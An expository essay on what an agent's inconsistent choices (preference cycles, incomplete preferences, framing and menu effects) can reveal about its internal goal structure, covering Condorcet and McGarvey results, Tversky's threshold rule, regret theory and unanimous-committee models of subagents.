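# Inferring an Agent's Internal Structure from Its Inconsistent Choices

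## What inconsistent choices are supposed to reveal

Decision theory describes an agent by its preferences, which rank its options and determine its choices. In the standard theory, a consistent ranking has to satisfy a few axioms. People violate these axioms, sometimes so regularly that an experimenter can predict the violations. One response is to dismiss the violations as mistakes. Another is to treat them as evidence, because the particular way an agent's choices conflict might show how its goals are organized.

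If inconsistent choices did reveal an agent's goal structure, they would be useful, because choices are easy to collect and goal structure is hard to observe. Goal structure here means the way goals are organised inside the agent (one goal, several competing goals, or rules tied to contexts), not the layout of a neural network's layers. It is especially hard to observe in a trained neural network, because training shapes whatever goals the network has and no programmer can supply a list of them.

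### Reading preferences off choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), but they still use his approach, revealed preference, to derive a ranking from observed choices and to test the axioms. It starts from a choice function, which records what the agent picks from every set of options, or menu, it could face. In the simplest version, x counts as at least as good as y if the agent picks x from some menu that also contains y. A variant uses only menus of two.

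When an agent is forced to choose between two options, the observer ends up with a preference or a tie for every pair, even if the agent has no view. An agent that will take either x or y may be indifferent, treating the two as equally good, or it may not rank them against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* gives a test, due to the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which the observer adds a small bonus to x and repeats the offer. An indifferent agent will now take x every time, because the bonus breaks the tie, while an agent that doesn't rank the options will still take either. The test is open to dispute because the observer has to know beforehand that the agent values the bonus.

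### The axioms

Completeness requires that, for any two options x and y, the agent finds x at least as good as y, y at least as good as x, or both. Someone who cannot rank two job offers, and still cannot rank them when one salary rises by £50 a year, has incomplete preferences.

Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The most striking violation is a cycle of preferences. For example, a flat-hunter might prefer the first flat to the second for its light, the second to the third for its quiet, and the third to the first for its location.

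The other two axioms concern the setting of a choice. Invariance to description means that rewording the options does not change the choice. A shopper who buys mince labelled "90% lean" but passes over the same mince labelled "10% fat" shows a framing effect. Invariance to the menu means that adding or removing a third option does not change the choice between two others. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a menu effect is a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange.

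Philosophers accept some of these axioms more readily than others. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she prefers. If she starts with A, she can trade it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with A again and 30 cents less. (The argument assumes that she will keep paying whatever has happened so far, which may not be true.) Completeness has weaker support. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that many decision theorists do not consider it a requirement of rationality, and ask only that the agent could extend its preferences into a coherent complete ranking. So a "violation" is a departure from an axiom, which is not necessarily a fault.

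The axioms are also not fully independent, because any agent with a strict cycle that has to choose from the full set will show a menu effect too. An agent might pick x over y, y over z and z over x, and then have to choose from all three. If it picks x, it has chosen x when z was available, though it picks z when those are the only two options. The same conflict arises if it picks y or z.

### Why a consistent agent gives little away

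If an agent's choices over a finite set of options satisfy every axiom, an observer can assign each option a number, its utility, so that the agent always chooses the available option with the highest number. Any other numbers in the same order would fit the choices equally well. The observer has therefore learned only a ranking of the options, which many different internal structures could produce.

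Imagine a buyer who scores three flats on light, quiet and location:

| | Light | Quiet | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat x | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Flat y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Flat z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If she adds up the scores, she ranks x over y over z. A buyer who cares only about light has the same ranking, so an observer can't tell the two apart by watching them choose among these flats. Different weights on the three columns might change the order, but as long as the weights stay fixed, the result is still a single transitive ranking. With more flats, in which light and quiet varied separately, an observer could find out that both matter to the first buyer, but still couldn't tell whether she has several goals or one goal with several ingredients.

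The same scores can also be combined in a different way. Each column can be treated as a subagent, a part of the agent with its own consistent preferences over the options. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the subagents' preferences into one choice. Under majority vote, flat x beats y (on light and location), y beats z (on light and quiet), and z beats x (on quiet and location). The buyer's preferences form a cycle even though each subagent's preferences are consistent. Daniel Muñoz's *Sources of transitivity* (2022) builds cases of this kind. Its subject is whether "better than" can be cyclic in ethics, but the arithmetic also applies to choice. A genuine cycle would rule out both the buyer with one goal and the buyer who adds with fixed weights, and to that extent it carries information that a consistent ranking lacks.

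The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites a general result behind the example. Steedman and Krause (1986) proved that no rule for deriving an overall preference from several partial rankings can satisfy four plausible conditions and also yield a complete and transitive ordering. An agent whose parts contribute only rankings must therefore violate one of the conditions or have an incomplete or intransitive ordering. Adding scores avoids the problem because it uses their sizes as well as their order.

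Consistent choices do not show that an agent has a single goal, however. Subagents that mostly agree can vote many times without producing a cycle. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) describes two procedures in which a person takes the most moral option available if it meets a condition, and otherwise takes the most selfish one. If the condition is that the moral option must not hurt her own interests too much, her choices will typically violate the menu axiom. If the condition is that the option must be moral enough, a single ranking reproduces all her choices. It places the options above the moral threshold first, in order of morality, and the rest after them, in order of self-interest. She has two goals and switches between them under both procedures, but under the second her choices don't reveal this.

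### Three inferences

The idea that violations carry some information is modest. Three bolder proposals each match one kind of violation to one kind of goal structure.

The first proposal is that cyclic preferences point to subagents that vote by majority. It goes back to the mathematician Kenneth May, who argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that we should expect people who judge by many criteria to have cyclic preferences, and that utility theory therefore misdescribes them in many economic situations. According to *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988), May thought the students in his experiment whose choices were cyclic had picked the option in each pair that was better on most of their criteria.

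Incomplete preferences are supposed to reveal subagents that can each veto a change. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this in a 2019 post, modelling an agent that keeps what it has unless every member of an inner committee agrees to a swap. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he withdrew his claim that such an agent need not follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that some alternative beats.

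Framing and menu effects are supposed to reveal rules that apply only in certain contexts. The formal work here concerns menus. Kalai and his co-authors discuss a diner who orders chicken when the only other dish is steak, but orders steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. They explain his choices with two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Extending this explanation from menus to wording is a further step that relies on psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports Payne, Bettman and Johnson's view that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, and that the framing influences the preferences they construct.

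The three inferences developed separately in economics, psychology and alignment writing, and no author seems to have set them out together. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) comes close. It uses Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable demands, as a constraint on how a single individual combines influences. The same discussion includes framing effects, reversals caused by an irrelevant third option, and the possibility of cyclic preferences.

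### Representation and mechanism

A representation is a model that reproduces an agent's choices, while a mechanism is the set of parts and processes that actually produce them. All three inferences depend on this distinction. For example, enough choice data could confirm that an agent chooses as a committee with vetoes would, which is a claim about a representation. But the same data might not settle whether the agent contains such a committee, because that is a claim about a mechanism.

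Economists have long disagreed about whether preferences describe choices or help cause them. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that standard economics does not address mental processes, and Binmore argues that preferences capture patterns of choice and do not cause them. Hausman treats preferences as states of mind that combine with beliefs to bring choices about. An economist can often predict demand without settling this question, but someone who wants to know what goals a network has must address it, because a representation of the network's choices need not match anything inside the network.

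A model with multiple rankings can reproduce an agent's choices and still be far from the mechanism that produced them. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a model can represent any choice function, since each menu can be assigned its own ranking. They therefore look for the smallest number of rankings that reproduces the choices, reasoning that a model with few rankings explains more. But even the smallest model can get the mechanism wrong. Suppose a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. Her mechanism is one ranking by size and a rule of manners. For slices of N different sizes, the smallest set of rankings that reproduces her choices has log₂N members, rounded up. With 16 slices, that is four rankings, and an observer who took them for four subagents would predict her choices correctly but be wrong about how she makes them.

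### From "would produce" to "shows"

Each inference has the same logical form. Structure S would produce violation V; the agent shows V; so the agent has S. As a piece of deduction this is invalid, in the way that "rain would wet the street, the street is wet, so it has rained" is invalid. It can still be good evidence. How good depends on the rivals, and Bayes' rule gives the relation for any rival explanation R:

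P(S | V) / P(R | V) = [P(V | S) / P(V | R)] × [P(S) / P(R)]

The odds of S against R after seeing the violation equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the violation's probability under S to its probability under R. If the violation is equally probable under both, observing it leaves the odds unchanged, even if S makes it very likely. A theorem that voting subagents can generate cycles is relevant only to P(V | S).

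Some of the rivals come from within the trio itself. Muñoz accepts that cycles have a possible source besides voting: the value of an option may shift with whatever it is up against, which makes context the cause. He also describes a cycle that needs only two dimensions and no vote. The political scientist Hannu Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, traces incomplete preferences to majority counting, with no veto anywhere. His example is a voter who compares candidates X and Y on three issues by five criteria, and the cells show which candidate comes out ahead:

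| Criterion | Foreign policy | Social policy | Education policy | Ahead on most issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant education | X | X | Y | X |
| Experience | X | Y | X | X |
| Negotiating skill | Y | X | X | X |
| Expertise | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Network | Y | Y | Y | Y |

X wins three to two if the voter counts criterion by criterion, but Y wins every issue three to two if the voter counts issue by issue. Nurmi's conclusion that the voter has no preference between them seems too quick, since a voter with a settled order of counting would have a settled choice. But the conclusion is plausible for a voter with no such order, and an observer who inferred a pair of vetoing subagents from that voter's hesitation would have the wrong structure.

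Other rivals involve no division among goals at all:

- noise, so that the same agent facing the same menu chooses differently from one time to the next;
- coarse discrimination, which makes small differences between options drop out of the comparison;
- hidden state, some internal variable that changes between one choice and another;
- information carried by the menu, from which the agent learns something about the options on it.

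To distinguish any of these alternatives from the favoured structure, an observer needs a prediction on which the two differ. For example, if three options are nearly tied, random slips should produce cycles in each direction about equally often. But people who use the same criteria and scores, and pick whichever option scores better on most criteria, should all cycle in the same direction, as all of May's cyclic students did.

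## Theory: cyclic preferences and majority voting

The flat-buyer's cycle is an instance of the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described for elections in the 18th century. The standard example has three voters. If the agent is a single person or network, the voters are its subagents. Voting theorists call a list of voters' rankings a profile.

| Voter | Ranking, best first | x over y? | y over z? | z over x? |
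|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | y, z, x | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | z, x, y | yes | no | yes |
| Votes in favour | | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each preference in the cycle wins by two votes to one. The buyer's scores give these same rankings, with light as voter 1, quiet as voter 2 and location as voter 3.

Two voters could not produce such a cycle. With only two, x beats y only if both rank x higher, and the two options tie if the voters disagree. If x beats y and y beats z, both voters must rank x above z, so z cannot beat x. An observer who assumes majority voting and sees a strict cycle can therefore conclude that the agent has at least three subagents. It is less clear that the cycle is evidence of majority voting.

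### Majority voting can produce any pattern

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting can produce any pattern of preferences between pairs of options in a finite set, not just a three-way cycle. However inconsistent an agent's preferences between these pairs are, there is some electorate of consistent voters whose majority has exactly the same preferences.

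The construction adds two voters for each pair. If a should beat b, and the other options are c, d and e, the two voters have these rankings:

- a, b, c, d, e
- e, d, c, a, b

Both voters rank a above b. They disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Two more voters can settle the next pair without changing the result for this one, and so on until every pair has the right winner. If the agent treats two options as tied, that pair needs no voters. For n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the construction needs at most n(n − 1) voters. For the cycle of x, y and z it gives six voters, the three in the table and a copy of each.

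With 30 options the construction could need 870 voters, an implausible number of subagents. Richard Stearns showed in 1959 that n + 2 voters are always enough for n options, which is 32 voters for 30 options. In 1964 Erdős and Moser, in *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*, reduced the number further by having each couple of voters settle many pairs of options at once. In the simplest case, both voters put one group of options above all the rest, but order the options within each group in opposite ways. They then agree on every comparison between the groups and cancel out within them. Combining couples of this general kind can produce any pattern on n options with on the order of n/log n voters.

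No construction can do much better than this, because a small electorate doesn't have enough possible profiles. Each voter has n! possible rankings, so k voters have at most (n!)^k profiles. There are 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns of strict preference, and each needs a profile of its own:

(n!)^k ≥ 2^(n(n−1)/2)

Taking logarithms and using log₂(n!) ≤ n log₂ n gives k ≥ (n − 1)/(2 log₂ n). The number of voters needed for the hardest patterns therefore keeps growing as the number of options grows, though more slowly.

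### What a limit on the number of voters buys

McGarvey's theorem is bad news for anyone who hopes to confirm majority voting from a cycle. A cycle never contradicts the hypothesis that the agent's subagents vote by majority, but neither does a consistent ranking, or any other set of pairwise preferences. As long as the number of subagents is open, the hypothesis rules nothing out. (It may still make some patterns much likelier than others: in Harrison-Trainor (2020), *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, three voters who rank three options at random have a cycle less than 6% of the time.)

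The hypothesis becomes testable once the observer limits the number of voters. With 30 options, three voters have at most (30!)³, or about 10^97, profiles, while the 435 pairs allow 2^435, or about 10^131, patterns of strict preference. Three voters can therefore produce fewer than one in 10^33 of the possible patterns, so the hypothesis passes a demanding test if an agent with 30 options shows one of them. The limit has to be low, because five voters have about 10^162 profiles, more than the number of patterns, and the same count no longer proves that there are patterns they cannot produce.

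An experiment with seven or fewer options can't refute a committee of three voters from an agent's strict pairwise preferences. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, generated every pattern of strict preference on up to 10 options and computed how many voters each one needs. Three voters were enough for every pattern on up to seven options. On eight options, three were enough for all but 96 of the 6,880 patterns, counting patterns that differ only in the names of the options as one. Five voters were enough for every pattern on up to 10 options.

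Bachmeier and colleagues also describe which patterns three voters can produce. The pairs on which two given voters agree are settled whatever the third voter thinks, and they form a transitive relation because both voters are consistent. On the remaining pairs those two voters cancel out and the third decides, so the preferences there can't contain a cycle. It must also be possible to reverse some of the preferences on these remaining pairs so that they form a transitive relation. A pattern comes from three voters exactly when its pairs can be split this way.

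An observer could use a computer to search for the committee. On random patterns of 100 options, Bachmeier and colleagues' program took 12.5 seconds on average to decide whether three voters could produce the pattern. Larger committees are harder to rule out. A counting argument shows that some pattern on 41 options needs more than five voters, but the only concrete examples they could give have more than 600 million options.

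The observer must also set the limit independently of the choices being explained. If the options differ on three attributes, and the observer suspects one subagent per attribute, three is a sensible limit. If the observer instead looks for the smallest committee that fits the data, one always exists, so finding it does not test the committee model.

### Vote shares

The size of each majority carries more information than its direction. A consistent voter can support at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, since a voter who supported all three would have a cyclic ranking. Averaging over all the voters gives

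P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) ≤ 2

where P(x, y) is the share of voters who rank x above y. The three Condorcet voters reach this limit exactly, with two-thirds support for each preference. Three majorities of 80% would add up to 2.4, so no electorate of consistent voters could produce them, however large it was. If an observer found such majorities among an agent's parts, at least some of the parts would have to be inconsistent themselves.

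Longer cycles allow bigger majorities. A consistent voter can support all but one of the preferences in a cycle, so with five options the shares of voters supporting each preference can add up to 4. Every preference in a cycle of five can therefore have an 80% majority, which is impossible in a cycle of three. For example, this happens when five voters have the rankings abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd.

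This test requires the size of the electorate as well as the winning margins in votes. Harrison-Trainor cites a theorem by Bernard Debord that any combination of margins can occur, provided that they are all odd or all even. For example, a three-way cycle in which each preference wins by 60 votes is possible, but only with at least 180 voters. An observer who knew only the margins would therefore learn nothing about whether the voters were consistent.

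Vote shares also restrict large patterns, even with no limit on the number of voters. In *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations*, Alon asked how large the weakest majority in a pattern can be, measured as the winner's lead divided by the number of voters. For almost all patterns on n options, the largest possible lead is of order 1/√n, so a hundred times as many options means a lead about a tenth as large. If every majority were decisive, the average voter's ranking would have to match the pattern on well over half of the pairs, but for almost all patterns, no ranking matches much more than half. A large, irregular pattern with strong support for every preference would therefore be hard to explain by consistent voters.

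Researchers usually see how often an agent chooses x over y, which may differ from the share of its subagents that prefer x. If the three Condorcet voters settle every choice by majority, the agent always picks x over y, y over z and z over x. These three frequencies add up to 3, although every voter is consistent. The inequality applies to choice frequencies only if a single ranking governs each choice, for example because a subagent picked at random each time makes the choice. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) calls this the mixture model of transitive preference and writes its main condition as P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1. This is the same inequality, since P(z, x) = 1 − P(x, z). For up to five options, applying it to every triple tests the model completely; for more options, the model has further conditions.

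So a cycle in which the agent makes each choice 80% of the time is evidence against subagents that take turns, but not against subagents that vote, since slightly noisy voting could easily produce it. The Condorcet voters would pass the test if they took turns, because each choice in the cycle would then occur two-thirds of the time, though an observer who looked only at which option the agent chose more often would still see a cycle. An agent can also fail the test without such a cycle. If it chooses x over y and y over z 90% of the time, but x over z only 60% of the time, the sum is 1.2, even though its more frequent choices rank x first, y second and z third.

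### One chooser with a threshold

A single chooser can have stable cyclic preferences without any voting. The psychologist Amos Tversky gave the best-known example. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), three options have these values on two dimensions:

| | Dimension I | Dimension II |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2e | 6e |
| y | 3e | 4e |
| z | 4e | 2e |

The chooser first compares two options on dimension I and takes the higher one if they differ by more than e. Otherwise she takes the one that is higher on dimension II. Options x and y differ by only e on dimension I, so she goes by dimension II and takes x. She takes y over z for the same reason. But z is 2e higher than x on dimension I, so she takes z over x, which completes the cycle.

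Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that the dimensions are compared in order of priority, as letters are when words are alphabetized, and "semiorder" means a ranking in which small differences don't count. In his example, an employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience but knows that intelligence scores are unreliable. If two candidates are within three IQ points of each other, she treats them as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one. This seems a sensible way to handle a noisy score, and she might use it for years without noticing that it can produce a cycle.

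An observer who explained her choices by majority voting would infer at least three subagents, because majority voting between two can't produce a cycle. But she has only two criteria, intelligence and experience. Even if we call these subagents, her choices don't result from a vote between them. She chooses by intelligence unless the options are too close on it to tell apart, and then she chooses by experience.

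The threshold rule has the same weakness as majority voting if the number of criteria is unlimited. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, study a version in which each criterion sorts options into good, neutral and bad, and only the difference between good and bad is large enough to count. A criterion on which *a* is good, *b* is bad and every other option is neutral makes *a* beat *b*. With one such criterion for every pair, the rule reproduces any pattern of strict pairwise preferences. Pairwise choices can therefore count against either explanation only if the number of parts is limited.

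### Voting as one way of weighing differences

Majority voting and the threshold rule are closer relatives than they seem. Tversky describes a general model in which the chooser compares two options one dimension at a time. On each dimension i she takes the difference in value, δᵢ, and applies a function φᵢ that determines how much this difference counts. She then adds up the results and prefers x to y if

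φ₁(δ₁) + φ₂(δ₂) + … + φₙ(δₙ) > 0

An advantage counts in an option's favor as much as an equal disadvantage counts against it, so φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ). If every φᵢ is linear, the comparison is the same as scoring each option separately and comparing totals. The threshold rule is a limiting case in which φ is zero for small differences. Majority voting is another, in which φ is +1 for any advantage and −1 for any disadvantage.

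The flat-buyer example shows how one can gradually become the other. Flat x beats z by 8 points on light but loses to it by 1 point on quiet and 1 on location. Suppose she raises the size of each difference to some power p before adding them up. At p = 1 she is comparing total scores, and her ranking is x, y, z. As p falls, large differences count for less relative to small ones, and she prefers x to z only as long as 8^p is greater than 2. Once p is below ⅓, she prefers z to x. Her other two preferences never change, so she now has a cycle. At p = 0 every difference counts as 1, so she is choosing by majority vote among the three attributes. Her rule changes only gradually as p passes ⅓, so it would not be natural to say that she acquires three voters at that point.

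Tversky proved that when each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, the model is always transitive with three or more dimensions only if every φᵢ is linear. With two dimensions, the functions must be identical except for a change of scale. Otherwise, some set of options will produce a violation, though the observer may not offer those options. If the model is right, a cycle shows that the agent doesn't weigh differences in proportion to their size, which is informative but much weaker than the claim that the agent contains voters.

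Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed in 1982, gives large differences extra weight instead of less. It concerns gambles. A person who chooses x over y compares what she receives with what she would have received from y, and a large disappointment hurts more than twice as much as one half its size. Here are three gambles on the colour of a ball, with each colour equally likely:

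| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | £30 | £20 | £10 |
| y | £10 | £30 | £20 |
| z | £20 | £10 | £30 |

Each gamble offers the same three prizes with the same chances, so someone who cared only about prizes and probabilities would be indifferent between them. Someone who fears regret prefers x to y, because she would regret missing £20 on red more than missing £10 on each of the other two colours. For the same reason, she prefers y to z and z to x. Someone who chose whichever gamble pays more on most colours would have the opposite cycle, because y pays more than x on two of the three colours, z pays more than y on two, and x pays more than z on two.

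### Observations that would separate the rivals

The colour gambles provide one way to separate voting from regret, since the two produce cycles in opposite directions. Changing the spacing of the options can help separate voting from a threshold. A vote depends only on which option is better on each criterion, so widening the gaps without changing the order should leave the cycle intact. In Tversky's example, however, if the values on dimension I were 2e, 4e and 6e, every gap would exceed the threshold. The chooser would then go by dimension I, ranking z first and x last, and her cycle would disappear. Tversky's students did cycle less often when he widened the gaps in probability between his gambles. The test is less clear if the subagents themselves overlook small differences, because widening a gap could then lead a subagent that had abstained to vote.

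The observer can also remove voters by making the options equal on all but two attributes. Subagents that each care about one attribute then have only two votes and can't produce a strict cycle, while a threshold chooser still can. A cycle among these options would therefore be strong evidence against voting by attribute. This seems to me the cleanest of these tests when the observer controls how the options differ.

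Offering all three options together may also help distinguish a threshold chooser from a majority of voters. Manzini and Mariotti extend the threshold rule to larger menus by letting the chooser eliminate options one criterion at a time. In Tversky's example, she first drops x because it is more than e below the best value on dimension I, then prefers y to z on dimension II, so she should pick y every time. The three Condorcet voters each have a different favourite, so they would need another rule to break the tie. If they compared two options and then put the winner against the third, their choice would depend on which pair came first. But a threshold chooser's choice would also depend on the order if she compared options in pairs, so this test works only if she eliminates by criterion.

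Tversky displayed the options in terms of his dimensions to try to get participants to think in those terms. All of these tests similarly require the observer to know which attributes the agent uses, because an observer with the wrong list won't know which gaps to widen or which voters to remove. This is harder to ensure for a trained network than for a student looking at a card that shows a prize and a probability.

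### Voting without cycles

Majority voting among subagents produces no cycles if their preferences are single-peaked, a condition that the economist Duncan Black analysed in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line, such as temperatures for a room, and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Voters can meet this condition even if they disagree completely about the favourite.

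Majorities then can't form a cycle. If temperature y lies between x and z, no voter ranks y last, because a voter whose favourite is on one side of y prefers y to the option on the other side. Suppose majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, so somebody prefers both z to x and x to y. That voter ranks y last, which is impossible. The same argument rules out the cycle in the other direction. The Condorcet voters can form a cycle because each of the three options is somebody's last choice, so whichever option is placed in the middle of the line, somebody ranks it last.

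Three subagents might want a room at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, each preferring whatever temperature is closer to its favourite. In a majority vote between any two temperatures, the one closer to 20 wins, because at least one of the other subagents always agrees with the middle one. The agent therefore chooses exactly as the middle subagent would alone, so its choices between temperatures can't reveal that the other two exist, even though they vote on every decision.

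Real electorates also often have majority preferences that one consistent person could hold. Bachmeier and colleagues examined the 354 complete majority patterns in PrefLib, a public collection of preference data on subjects from films and sushi to political elections, with 4 to 44,000 voters per dataset. All but about 60 of the patterns were transitive.

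## Theory: incomplete preferences and vetoes

Majority voting settles almost every comparison, so subagents that vote this way can be impossible to detect from an agent's choices. When each subagent can veto a change, comparisons often go unsettled, because the agent has no preference between two options that its subagents rank differently. The second inference starts from missing preferences and concludes that the subagents have vetoes.

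### Detecting a missing preference

An agent with no preference between two options can show this in two ways. If it already has one of them, it may refuse to swap it for the other, whether it starts with pepperoni pizza or mushroom. If it has neither and must take one, it may take pepperoni on one occasion and mushroom on another. John Wentworth's work on subagents relies on the first behaviour, while the philosopher Elliott Thornley, his main critic on this subject, usually relies on the second.

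An indifferent agent might do either of these things too, especially if swapping is a slight nuisance. Ruth Chang's test with a small bonus, also known as the small-improvement test, tells the two apart. If x⁺ is x with the bonus added, the agent has a gap in its preferences, rather than a tie, when three things are true:

- it has no settled choice between x and y;
- it reliably takes x⁺ over x;
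- it still has no settled choice between x⁺ and y.

The second condition confirms that the agent values the bonus, so the observer doesn't have to know it beforehand.

The observer should run the test with options the agent doesn't already have. An agent with a complete ranking may value an option more because it already has it, and would then refuse a slightly improved alternative even though its ranking has no gaps.

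### A committee that must agree

Wentworth's original example is a committee of two ordering a pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They accept a swap only if it makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off. If they have a plain cheese pizza, they will swap it for anything with a topping. If they have pepperoni, they will swap it only for a pizza with both toppings, because the pepperoni lover vetoes a pizza with only mushrooms.

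Every swap this committee accepts raises at least one member's score and lowers nobody's, so the total score goes up each time and the committee never returns to a pizza it has given up. The stamp collector's money pump therefore doesn't work on it, even though no member's ranking matches the committee's choices.

A single eater could make the same choices among these four pizzas as the committee does. This eater would give cheese a utility of 0, each single topping 1 and both toppings 2, and wouldn't swap between equals. A pizza with extra pepperoni would distinguish this eater from the committee, provided that the pepperoni lover values the extra. The single eater would swap mushroom for it, but the committee's mushroom lover would veto the swap.

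*Why Not Subagents?*, the 2023 post by Wentworth and David Lorell, shows that this holds in general. They call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them, the pattern the small-improvement test checks for. Without that pattern, a utility function is enough to represent the agent's preferences. If the agent has no preference between x and y, or between y and z, it can't prefer x to z, because y would then be the third option in the pattern. The options therefore fall into groups with no preferences inside them, the groups form a single ranking, and each group's position can serve as its utility.

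### Every acyclic preference has a committee

Wentworth claims that a committee that decides unanimously can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycle. He counts the agent as preferring x to z whenever a chain of preferences leads from one to the other. This matters because unanimity is transitive, so if every member prefers x to y and y to z, every member prefers x to z. An agent that preferred x to y and y to z but had no preference between x and z would be evidence against a committee with vetoes.

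The proof builds the committee from complete rankings. If the agent doesn't rank x and y, adding a preference for x over y can't create a cycle, because a cycle would require a chain of preferences from y to x, and the agent would then already prefer y to x. Repeating this step for the remaining unranked pairs produces a complete ranking with x above y. Starting with y over x instead produces one with y above x. If the committee includes two such rankings for every pair that the agent doesn't rank, its members all share the agent's preferences and disagree about every other pair.

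Such a committee is usually much larger than necessary. The order dimension, which Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced in 1941, is the smallest number of complete rankings whose unanimous agreements reproduce the original preferences. In 1951, Toshio Hiraguchi proved that with four or more options, the order dimension is at most half the number of options, so 30 options need at most 15 vetoers.

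An example with more toppings shows how the order dimension can exceed two. Suppose an eater prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and at least one more. The menu has three toppings, and she can order any one of them or any two. She has no preference between pepperoni alone and mushroom with anchovy, so some committee member must rank pepperoni alone higher. Likewise, some member must rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with anchovy. These can't be the same member, whose ranking would then have to run in a circle:

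pepperoni > mushroom and anchovy > mushroom > pepperoni and anchovy > pepperoni

The same argument applies to anchovy alone, so the committee needs at least three members, and three are enough. With n toppings, the pizzas with one topping and those with all but one require a committee of n members.

The order dimension gives only the minimum number of vetoers. Ten vetoers with two distinct rankings between them produce the same preferences as two vetoers. The order dimension also doesn't increase steadily with incompleteness. An agent with no preferences among 100 options has an order dimension of two, because a ranking and its reverse order every pair of options differently. Since this is true of any ranking, an observer would know nothing about which one the first vetoer held.

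Unanimity is still easier to falsify than majority voting. By McGarvey's theorem, majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, including cycles, which a unanimous committee can't produce. But any incomplete preferences that are transitive fit some unanimous committee perfectly, whether or not the agent has parts that correspond to the committee's members.

### Gambles

Wentworth's argument covers options with certain outcomes. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had already proved a version for gambles in 2004, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. They keep the other standard assumptions, including independence, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportions doesn't change the preference between them. They show that there is then a set U of utility functions such that gamble p is at least as good as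 gamble q exactly when

E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

Here E_p[u] is the average utility of p under u. Each function in U can be treated as a committee member that judges gambles by its own expected utility. If the preferences are complete, one function is enough. If they aren't, U may need infinitely many functions even when there are only a few possible prizes, so the committee may not be finite.

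In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley gives the example of someone who judges careers by love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. One member of her committee weights love at 0.6 and money at 0.4, and the other does the reverse.

| Career | Love | Money | First member's score | Second member's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| A⁺ | 0 | 11 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
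| B | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Both members prefer A⁺ to A, but they disagree about B, so these careers pass the small-improvement test.

An agent can prefer one gamble to another even if she would have no preference between them once she knew their outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains job offer A and which contains B, and somebody adds a small bonus to the offer in the second envelope. Whichever way the coin lands, she would have no preference between the two offers if she could see them. But both members of her committee give the second envelope a higher expected score, because each envelope is equally likely to contain either job and only the second has the bonus.

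Philosophers disagree about whether she must take the bonus. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that she must, and reject the view that a gamble is permissible if it is sure not to give her an outcome she likes less. An observer can use the envelopes to test what the vetoers evaluate. If they judge expected utility, the agent takes the bonus every time, but if they compare final outcomes case by case, it may sometimes turn the bonus down.

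### Hidden state

Incomplete preferences can also represent choices that depend on how the agent got where it is. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. An observer who recorded only the cities would see her preference reverse. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route. She can't move directly from one version to the other, so she has no preference between them. The rest of her preferences may now be free of cycles, and if so, a committee can represent them in the usual way.

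His main example is a financial market. Each trader refuses trades that make him worse off, so the market behaves like a committee whose members each have a veto. Its hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. Two markets with the same prices may respond differently to the same offer because different traders hold the money, and traders won't redistribute their wealth on their own. Unlike most such committees, this one has real members, whom the observer could interview.

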